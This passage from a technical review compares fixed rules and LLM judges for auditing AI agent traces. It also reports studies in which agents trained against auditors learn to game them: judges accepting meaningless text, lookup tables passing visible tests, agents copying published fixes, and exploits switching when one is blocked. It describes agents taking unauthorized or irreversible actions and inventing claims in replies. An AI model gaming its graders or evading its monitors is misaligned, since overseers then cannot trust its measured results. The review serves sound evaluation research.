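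The best of these models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the leading models, so the miss rates are probably out of date.

Training a judge on known violations can make it worse at finding others. Yang and colleagues trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on examples of insecure code. The model missed 59% of insecure code before training and none afterwards, with only 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of the cases in which code gamed its tests. Even after training on all 153,581 of their examples, it missed 70% of the gaming cases, compared with 49% before any training. A judge's score on the kinds of violations it was trained on is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a new kind.

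### Finding the faulty step

An auditor often has to find where an agent went wrong as well as detect that it did. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on 148 traces from research and programming tasks. People marked 841 errors in these traces and assigned each to one of 21 categories. When TRAIL was released, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% at identifying both the step and the category. That figure is now out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that LLMs can't read traces.

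Sanayei and colleagues reported newer scores in October 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. In one, the model reads the trace in a single pass. In the other, the model searches the trace for evidence as part of Scale AI's system, which checks each claim against its source in a separate step before the claim can support a verdict.

| Score | Research, single pass | Research, evidence checked | Programming, single pass | Programming, evidence checked |
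|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories present (F1) | .46 | .53 | .47 | .68 |
| Share of faulty steps found | .55 | .73 | .21 | .43 |
| Share found with the right category | .22 | .44 | .04 | .10 |

Across all 148 traces, the single pass finds and correctly categorizes about 18% of errors on average, and the evidence-checking system about 37%. That is a large improvement on 2025 but still a poor basis for concluding that an agent made a particular mistake at a particular step. The programming traces are probably harder partly because they are much longer. The test is also stricter than many audits. A judge gets no credit for finding the right step if it chooses a neighboring category, and an auditor checking one defined requirement doesn't have to choose among 21 categories.

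*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) also found that how well a model judges depends on how it reads the trace. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did badly in a single pass, and 23% of the programming traces were too long for it to read at all. When a system from the testing company Deepchecks had the same model assess each step separately, people had also marked 82% of the steps it flagged in research tasks, up from 29%. The 82% and 29% are shares of the steps the judge flagged, whereas Scale AI's figures are shares of the marked errors, so comparing them doesn't show which system is better. Both companies were testing their own products.

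### One reading of the rubric or one per criterion

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge can apply them all at once or one at a time. Judging each criterion in a separate reading is meant to prevent the halo effect, which psychologists described in human raters a century ago. A rater who likes one quality of a piece of work tends to score its other qualities higher too. An LLM that has just decided an agent was polite might similarly score it more leniently on whether it disclosed a fee.

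Rao and Callison-Burch ran three LLM judges with one reading for all criteria and with a separate reading for each, asking for a verdict on every criterion both times. Separate readings cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and didn't change their main conclusions about how the judges compare with decision models or how much their errors overlap. Sanayei and colleagues found a small advantage in grouping criteria that depend on the same evidence. Investigating every criterion separately raised the cost by 63% and slightly lowered accuracy (F1 fell by .01), apparently because the judge kept repeating the same searches.

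Neither study tested a single overall verdict on the whole rubric, which is riskier than a separate verdict on each criterion. Mistakes on single criteria add up, as false alarms do across a set of fixed rules. If a judge wrongly fails each met criterion 5% of the time, independently, it will fail about 40% of the runs that meet all ten criteria. Separate verdicts don't remove these errors, but they let a reviewer see which criterion caused a failure and correct any mistake. They also let a team combine the verdicts with a formula, as the studies of clinicians recommend.

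### Decision models and shared mistakes

Decision models are much cheaper than LLM judges. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared TypeSafe's Jev with four LLM judges on 5,219 agent traces from four collections. The figures are averages over the collections, except for cost and the share of traces with a usable verdict.

| Judge | Developer | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Usable verdicts | Cost per verdict |
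|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe | 77% | 79% | .78 | 96% | $0.0002 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 92% | 64% | .74 | 94% | $0.0149 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 52% | 76% | .61 | 99.9% | $0.0013 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 93% | 49% | .56 | 59% | $0.0084 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | 92% | 37% | .49 | 94% | $0.0049 |

Jev had the highest F1 overall at about 1/76 of GLM's cost, but GLM did better on two of the four collections. Every judge rated risk from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a flag. GLM evidently gave ratings that high less often, so its F1 might have matched Jev's with a lower cut-off. Wang and Gao also didn't test any judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results don't show how Jev compares with those companies' models.

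Rao and Callison-Burch tested LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in two price tiers per company, but no flagship model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 27 comparisons with the cheaper tier, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. The LLMs cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

Despite their different designs, the judges made many of the same mistakes in a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, which limits how well each could catch the other's errors. The test used the 84 graded items on which Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label. The three LLMs gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched, allowing for the judges' shared severity. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

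Some of these apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. Shared training material is another possible cause. The Decider is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and its released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the LLM judges, to label some of its examples. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed how it trained Jev.

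Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge. Averaging worked for Goldberg's psychologists because many of their errors differed and so cancelled out, but it can't remove errors that every judge makes.

This also limits what a team can learn from agreement between judges. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to decide which criteria to keep. If all judges agree on a criterion for 18 of 20 outputs, it gets a score of (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or .86, and the method drops criteria that score below a set threshold. On one benchmark with human labels, dropping them raised agreement between judges and people from a κ of .60 to .74. The method also picks the criteria that best separate good systems from poor ones. On one set of financial tasks, 49 of these did as well at ranking the systems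 as 131 criteria chosen at random.

κ improved partly because the method drops criteria that judges disagree on. That is acceptable when the aim is to rank systems. In an audit, however, a criterion such as "explained the fee fairly" may be a legal duty, and dropping it would leave that duty unchecked. The method would also keep a criterion that every judge misreads in the same way, so a team still needs some human labels for each criterion it relies on.

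## Rules and judges tested on the same traces

Three experiments ran fixed rules and model judges on the same agent traces. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the experiments tested different requirements, gave their judges different evidence and used different methods to decide which verdicts were correct. On web tasks, the rules rejected many successful runs, while an LLM judge accepted many failed ones. At a simulated refund desk, a judge that checked every step caught more faults than eight rules did. On office-style tasks, an LLM judge missed about two in five of the safety violations that coded checks found.

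### Recognizing success on web tasks

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,302 traces of agents working on websites. The tasks come from five older benchmarks, and four models drove the agents. One task is to find the latest listing for a white Google Pixel phone and post a comment offering $10 less than the asking price. Experts read the traces and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused unwanted side effects or repeated itself. The older benchmarks had rules for grading their tasks, so both those rules and 12 LLM judges could be checked against the experts' labels.

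The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, while the most precise LLM judge had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Precision here is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. The rules therefore rejected 44% of the successful runs. For an auditor that looks for violations, recall would instead be the share of violations it caught.

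An auditor would want to know how well each method flags failures, which also depends on how many runs succeeded. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer judges on 292 of these traces, 32% of which were successful. At that success rate, the 2025 figures imply the following results for 1,000 runs:

| | Rules | Most precise LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged, of 680 | 645 (95%) | 565 (83%) |
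| Successful runs flagged, of 320 | 141 (44%) | 54 (17%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 91% |
| Total mistakes | 176 | 169 |

The two methods make about the same number of mistakes, but the rules' mistakes are mostly false alarms and the judge's are mostly misses. The rules are more precise than the judge at recognizing success and less precise at flagging failure, so the claim "rules are more precise" in a summary of this benchmark is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it refers to.

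The rules' false alarms probably come from overly strict matching, the same fault that audits found in coding benchmarks. If the phone costs $260, a rule that looks for "$250" in the comment will reject "I'll give you ten dollars less than you're asking". An LLM judge can accept either wording.

Detecting side effects is closer to an audit, and here the judge did badly. Its precision was about 7%, meaning the experts found side effects in about 1 of every 14 runs it flagged. Side effects were presumably rare, which lowers precision even for a good judge. But if 7% of the runs had side effects, flagging runs at random would have been just as precise. The older benchmarks' rules graded only success, so the experiment can't show whether rules would have detected side effects better.

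Unlike the 2025 judge, several newer LLM judges seem to err much as the 2025 rules did, rejecting many good runs and accepting few bad ones. Subramanian's tests included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall of 35% to 65%. The sample had only about 93 successful runs, so each recall figure could be off by around 10 points. The figures imply that these judges accepted at most about 9% of the failed runs, compared with about 17% for the 2025 judge. Kev-4B, a small decision model, was closer to the 2025 judge, with a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%.

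Most of the 2026 evidence shows that judges are stricter than people, and a strict judge has lower recall for success, so lower recall does not mean that LLMs have become worse at recognizing success. The newer judges also returned a probability with each verdict, so a team that wanted fewer false alarms could try lowering the cut-off for accepting a run.

### When a judge's errors depend on the agent

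Developers often use a judge to compare two versions of an agent. The comparison can still be fair if the judge makes the same errors on both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether judges' errors stay the same across agents, using data that included 1,106 of the AgentRewardBench traces, and found that they often don't. A judge based on GPT-4o wrongly accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent produced them.

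A difference of that size can make one of two equally successful agents look better than the other. Suppose two agents each succeed at 30% of their tasks, and the judge accepts 83% of the successful runs from both. If it also accepts 4.7% of one agent's failures and 17.9% of the other's, their measured success rates will be 28% and 37%.

A team might try to correct the second figure with the error rates it had measured on the first agent:

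(37.4 − 4.7) / (83 − 4.7) = 41.8%

That is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected figure was. The formula assumes the judge accepts 4.7% of the second agent's failures too, so it treats the extra acceptances as successes and then scales them up. In Li's data on coding agents, reusing an old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Those data cover 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, each assessed by three LLM judges on patches that the projects' own tests had already graded. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, possibly because those patches look more convincing. Some coding benchmarks also have tests that reject correct solutions. More capable agents presumably write more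 of these solutions, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. No one has yet had people review the patches to check.

The judges' verdicts also saved little human labeling. When Li combined them with correct labels for 80 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between two versions shrank by only 5%.

### Faults inserted at the refund desk

Mohammadi's study needed no human labels. It started with scripted runs that followed the refund procedure exactly. A program then made one change to a run and replayed the edited calls, so every result still came from the simulated shop. The final set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

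Two of the judges used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other received every step and an instruction to check each one against the procedure.

| Fault | Flagged by eight rules | Flagged by reply-only judge | Reply-only judge, paired discrimination | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
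| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | 100% | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% | 100% | +.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | +.16 | 18% |
| All faults | 67% | 61% | +.16 | 86% |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | 0% | 33% | | 0% |

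The first four faults leave the final reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, which on a typical results page would look like partial success. **Paired discrimination** corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

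Paired discrimination is +1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart. The reply-only judge flagged half of the 50 runs with an invented promise. It flagged only the faulty run in 10 of the 50 pairs and only the original in two, and it gave both runs the same verdict in the other 38. Its paired discrimination is therefore (10 − 2) / 50, or +.16.

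Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall detection rate would have overstated the judge's ability to detect faults. That gives 61% − 33%, or 28 points, while the paired figure for all faults is 16 points. Among clean runs, the judge flagged 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent had escalated because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Mohammadi could insert a skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount only where a refund was due, so those faults were in the kind of case that the judge tended to flag anyway. Pairing removes this effect because each original is the same kind of case as its faulty copy.

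The rules' results depend heavily on the study's design. Mohammadi wrote the rules and chose the faults for the same small desk, and the clean runs satisfy every rule by construction. The rules detected 67% of the faults because they cover four of six equally common types. They detected none of the other two types because no rule required the agent to read the policy and none checked the reply.

**Evidence and instructions.** The step-checking judge and the reply-only judge received different evidence and different instructions. To separate the two effects, Mohammadi also gave the model every step but asked it only whether the reply was a good resolution. Its paired discrimination on the first four faults was +.69, compared with +1.00 when it was told to check each step. It still caught every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked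 up the order twice. The judge needed the steps to detect any of the four faults, but it overlooked the less obvious ones unless it was told to look for them.

The step-checking judge's main weakness was in checking the agent's final reply. The program added one of four invented sentences to the reply. The judge caught one of these, an apology with a €10 voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In one run, the agent wrote "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere in the trace. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it. Checking the reply in a separate pass might help, but Mohammadi did not test that.

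Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model given the same step-checking prompt, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its detection rate was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. Because three quarters of the runs were faulty, its F1 was .85, higher than the rules' .80. A team choosing between the two by F1 on this test set would have picked the Llama judge, even though it couldn't tell faulty runs from clean ones. The judge still named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. It may have been able to locate faults but not to conclude that a run had none, though a test with one prompt isn't enough to establish that.

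**The software that runs the model.** Mohammadi ran the judges in August and again in October 2026, after an update to Ollama, the program that runs the model. The model and prompts stayed the same. The step-checking judge gave the same verdict both times on 392 of the 400 runs, the reply-only judge on only 289. The reply-only judge's detection rates on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination on them stayed at zero. A judge that has no evidence for its verdicts may be especially sensitive to small technical changes. Teams that run their own judge should also recheck it after updating this software.

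Running the step-checking judge three times and taking the majority vote tripled the running time and produced no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three readings had flagged the run.

### Weaker results on real agent runs

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 runs. The eight rules and a check of the outcome flagged 13 of these runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although in the same session it caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program inserted.

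The inserted early stops were easier to recognize because they all ended with a message that the agent was looking into the matter. In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The reply-only judge did better on these 13 runs, flagging 11, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed.

These numbers don't measure how accurate the rules were, because the labels were partly based on the rules. Some of the judges' extra flags may be correct. The step-checking judge flagged four runs that the rules passed, and in each one the agent had repeated a call, which the rules don't check for. The agent and the judges were also the same model, which may have affected the results.

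The real runs also show how hard it can be to say what counts as a violation. In 17 of the 27 runs that only the added sequence rule flagged, the agent passed the case to a colleague without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires the check before any money moves, and no money had moved. But it also has the agent escalate when a customer is not eligible, which seems to imply the agent has already checked. Whoever wrote the procedure would have to decide whether those 17 runs were violations.

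### Safety violations in Claw-Eval

Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, such as sorting email, managing scheduled jobs and advising a simulated client. Ye and colleagues combine three measures into one score for each attempt:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished. Robustness measures whether the agent recovered from errors that the researchers injected, such as a service that temporarily refused requests. Safety is 0 if a coded rule finds a forbidden action and 1 otherwise.

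In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list has three people called Zhang. An agent that writes to any of them without asking which one gets zero for the attempt. Nine of the 14 models that Ye and colleagues tested scored zero on all three attempts. The penalty is the same for minor and severe violations, on the grounds that a single forbidden, irreversible action makes an agent unfit for use. A single false alarm therefore also reduces an otherwise perfect run to zero.

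Ye and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could replace the coded checks. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the grader. The judge's misses are the problems that the coded checks found and it did not:

| Judge's evidence | Safety violations missed | Robustness problems missed | False alarms on 50 clean cases |
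|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grader code | 12 of 27 (44%) | 15 of 118 (13%) | 0 |
| The same, plus full service logs | 12 of 27 (44%) | 16 of 118 (14%) | 2 |

The 44% miss rate is based on only 27 violations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 63%. In a larger test on agents from all 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 38.5%, with a narrower interval of 29% to 49%.

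The basic version of the judge had the full transcript, although Ye and colleagues call it "trajectory-opaque", and adding the logs did not help it catch any of the 12 violations. Its misses therefore do not seem to come from being unable to see the agent's steps. They conclude that the judge could read the rules but could not reliably apply them across a long record, and that it sometimes justified the agent's violations. The misses included irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed them and transactions that nobody had authorized.

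Gemini 3 Flash is a light model, and a stronger one might miss far fewer violations. But on 100 open-ended grading items from the workflow tasks, such as the quality of a written summary, Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the same score as human raters 96% of the time. It had trouble specifically with applying a program's checks by reading the code. A company that already has the code can run it, so it would be more useful to test how well the judge finds violations for which nobody has written a rule.

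The experiment can't show whether the coded checks missed any violations, because the checks themselves defined what counted as one. Any additional violation that the judge found would have counted as a false alarm. Also, only 86 of the 300 tasks have safety rules, so in the other 214 an agent could do something harmful and still get full marks for safety.

A human check partly addresses this problem. Two annotators reviewed the 27 problems that the judge had missed in the five-agent test, without knowing which system had flagged them. The final human verdict agreed with the coded checks on all 12 safety violations and on 13 of the 15 robustness problems. The annotators applied the tasks' own rules, so the flags were mostly correct under those rules.

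The annotators also reviewed 100 cases on which the coded checks and the judge agreed. They rejected 3 of the 50 that both had flagged and found a problem in 2 of the 50 that both had cleared. If that 2-in-50 rate held across the more than 2,000 traces in the comparison, both methods would have missed about 80 problems, while the coded checks found 145. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why a comparison should include human review of some runs that neither method flagged.

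### Why the experiments point in different directions

| | AgentRewardBench | Refund desk | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Complete the task | Follow a procedure and make no unsupported claims | Avoid listed actions |
| Judge's evidence | The trace | The reply alone, or every step | The transcript and grader code, with or without service logs |
| Source of the correct verdict | Experts who read the traces | The program that inserted the faults | The coded checks, with a human review of some cases |

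Whether a rule or a model judge works better depends mostly on the requirement being checked. A web task can succeed in many ways, so rules that expect a particular result reject successful runs. In Claw-Eval, a rule that lists forbidden actions is nearly the requirement itself, so an LLM judge can at best match it. The refund desk study has both kinds of requirement. Code can check eligibility, but detecting an invented promise requires understanding what the agent said, and the model judge in that study performed poorly.

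Rules and judges can also disagree because they enforce different requirements. Li compared two customer-service agents on 155 tasks from τ-bench. One agent led by nine points on the benchmark's database check, but an LLM judge ranked the other higher because it penalized the first agent for a procedural habit that the check doesn't measure. The judge's ranking may be correct if the company requires the procedure, while the database check's ranking is correct if only the outcome matters. More accurate graders would not settle the disagreement, because the company first has to decide which requirement to enforce.

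Service logs didn't help the judge in Claw-Eval because the transcript already contained every tool call. In the study by Setia and colleagues, access to the environment helped an LLM find many more harms because some of them were hard to recognize from the trace alone. More evidence helps a judge that lacks a necessary fact, but it may not help one that has the fact and fails to apply the rule.

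The choice of who or what supplies the correct verdicts can decide the result of a test. In the calculation for 1,000 web runs, the judge accepted 266 successful runs and the rules accepted 179, so the judge accepted at least 87 successful runs that the rules rejected. If AgentRewardBench had used its rules as the standard, as Claw-Eval did, it would have counted all of those as the judge's mistakes and given the rules a perfect score. Experts can also be wrong, but comparing the rules with their verdicts can reveal the rules' errors.

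None of the three original experiments used a judge close to the best models of late 2026, so the judges' detection rates are probably lower than current models would achieve, at least where the judge had the evidence it needed.

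## What happens when agents are trained or selected to pass the audit

AgentRewardBench, the refund desk and Claw-Eval all tested rules and judges on fixed traces. When developers use an auditor's verdicts to train an agent or choose among versions of it, the traces change in response. The agent then produces more of whatever the auditor accepts, including violations the auditor misses. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models exploited both rules and model judges. Engineers could often close a gap in a rule once they found it, but a judge's gaps were harder to list, and closing one could lead the model to another.

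### Goodhart's law and published cut-offs

Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects applicants by the number of books in their parents' home, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn of this can buy books that nobody will read.

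Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game called strategic classification. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects each case. The other player, Contestant, knows the classifier and may then alter the case at a cost. Contestant weighs acceptance against that cost, and Jury wants verdicts that are correct about the original case.

Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, a place is worth €400 to every family, and a book costs €10. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every family with 61 to 99 books will buy enough to pass, spending at most €390, and none of their children will be better prepared. The school can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 139. A family with 100 books will still buy the missing 39, but a family with 99 would need 40, which cost as much as the place is worth. The school then gets the families it wanted, though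 many of them had to buy useless books.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure like this one. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even getting close to the optimum is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier.

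Raising the cut-off works only because books cost money and the school knows how much. An AI agent can write "eligibility confirmed" with almost no effort, so a rule that looks for this sentence is useless once the agent has learned to write it. Goodhart's law matters little for a rule that checks the eligibility service's log instead, because the easiest way to create a log entry is to run the check. It matters far more for a predictive rule, such as one that flags runs with over 40 tool calls, because an agent could combine its actions into fewer calls and pass without behaving any better.

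### Why accuracy on a fixed set can mislead

Accuracy on a test set depends on how common each kind of case is in that set. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of ordinary answers but accepts 90% of a certain kind of empty answer. If empty answers make up one in 1,000 of the test cases, the judge's accuracy is still about 98%. If training the agent makes them half of all answers, the judge's accuracy falls to 54%, although the judge hasn't changed.

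Some errors are much more dangerous in training than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise largely cancels out over many examples because it raises some scores and lowers others, but bias consistently raises scores for the same features, so a model can learn to produce them.

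Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. Their models learned to program by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. At random, the researchers reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. If A is the correct training signal and p is the chance of a reversal, the average signal is

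(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. The main model's average score was within one point of its score with correct results, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points.

Replacing the tests with an LLM that predicted their results sometimes hurt performance more. The model's best score was .90 with real tests, .87 with a larger LLM as the judge and .70 with a smaller one. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made. The results still support their conclusion that a judge's error rate alone isn't enough to predict how well it will work in training.

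### Rules and model judges in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied programs that compare a model's answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. It tested three widely used rule-based checkers, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. However, they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer had an unusual form. The checkers did worse on harder problems and on answers from stronger models.

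A model in training gets no credit for a correct answer that a rule rejects. Huang and colleagues therefore let a small LLM overturn the rules' rejections and used the combined verdicts as the reward.

| Judge that could overturn a rejection | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Best average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules alone) | | | 55.0% |
| Small general LLM | .68 | .49 | 57.3% |
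| Same LLM, trained further as a judge | .73 | .62 | 55.6% |

The extra training made the judge more accurate on fixed data but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 steps, the rewards from this judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent marks on a sample of the answers kept falling. The model being rewarded had learned to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted. GPT-4o's marks are credible because they agreed closely with human marks on 1,000 answers (κ = .93).

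Another judge, xVerify, was more accurate on the same rejected answers than either judge in the table, yet its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training, so greater accuracy was not itself the cause of the exploitation. xVerify returns a verdict directly, like the decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, while the exploited judge wrote out its reasoning first. Text written by an agent can sway the judge that reads it, and Huang and colleagues suspect that written reasoning gives such text more opportunities to influence the verdict.

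The untrained judge also had serious flaws, but the model never exploited them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes hits on it by chance, so they multiply three quantities:

exposure = responses per training step × share that contain the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per training step, an exploit that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. An exploit that appears in 0.5% of responses and gets past the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The model should learn the first exploit sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

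Lyu and colleagues taught a small model 14 known exploits in varying amounts, then trained it against seven judges. The model exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. The first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Among the four main judges, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance (an AUROC of .38, where chance is .5).

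All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. When a model rarely solves a problem, an exploit may be the only attempt in its group that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of sudden improvement on tasks that the agent used to fail. In the three runs without planted exploits, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps, so the study doesn't show how often exploitation happens naturally.

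### Rubrics as rewards

Most questions about an agent's conduct have no reference answer, as mathematics problems do, so the closest evidence comes from training on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions while an LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different companies reviewed the criteria that the model had newly gained credit for meeting.

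With a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, all three reviewers rejected 39% of the new medical credits at the start of training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point.

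The rubrics also had a flaw that even a perfect judge would not have fixed. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. When the three reviewers used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A team writing criteria for an agent could make the same mistake by listing every step the agent must mention and forgetting to penalize false statements.

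### Tests as rewards for coding agents

Software tests are fixed rules, and agents exploit them too. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding agent to fix problems in real projects, with tests as the reward. The tests checked only the finished code, so an agent could pass by finding the published fix online. The team then audited each trace against a list of suspicious patterns and penalized runs that matched. During training, an AI reviewer kept looking for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

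| Average over three benchmarks | Tests alone | Tests and trace audit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a listed shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a listed shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Anyone comparing the two agents on tests alone would have chosen the first. The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the team used the same audit to train the second agent and to measure its shortcuts. Any shortcut missing from the audit's list would count as an honest pass.

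A developer can get the same result by selection, without training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build programs from a written specification. The agents could run one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the specified features worked together. In one case, a search program generated several versions of a compiler and picked the one that did best on the visible tests. It chose a lookup table of correct outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, over a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Such blatant cases were rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination, with no sign of intent to cheat.

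*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence that training increases shortcut-taking. It tested two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and initial training, on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. The model later trained mainly to imitate example answers took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

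### Gaps in rules and gaps in judges

A gap in a rule has an exact boundary and doesn't change until somebody edits the code, so engineers can look for it before training starts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many odd answers and compared the verdicts of faulty checkers with those of stricter versions. The stricter versions removed every wrong acceptance he had measured on those answers. But repairing one existing mathematics checker meant accepting answers in fewer forms, which could add to the wrongful rejections that Huang and colleagues found.

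Engineers can also make exploits harder to carry out. Simple changes to the environment, such as keeping the grader's files out of the agent's reach, cut exploits in Thaman's benchmark by 88% without lowering the success rate. But fixes don't always work. When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more thorough, the difference between visible and hidden pass rates shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

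Nobody can define the limits of an LLM judge's gaps in the same way. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit the model had learned. The model switched to a different one, and the exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Retraining the judge may not help either, because Huang and colleagues' judge became easier to exploit after further training.

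Different judges can also miss the same errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. An agent built on a related model is especially likely to make the same mistakes as the judge, and training on the judge's verdicts would reinforce them.

These differences favor rules where a rule can express the requirement, but a strong judge may still be the better source of reward where it can't. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training with a strong model judge became more important as answers became harder to check by rule.

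### Secret and rotating checks

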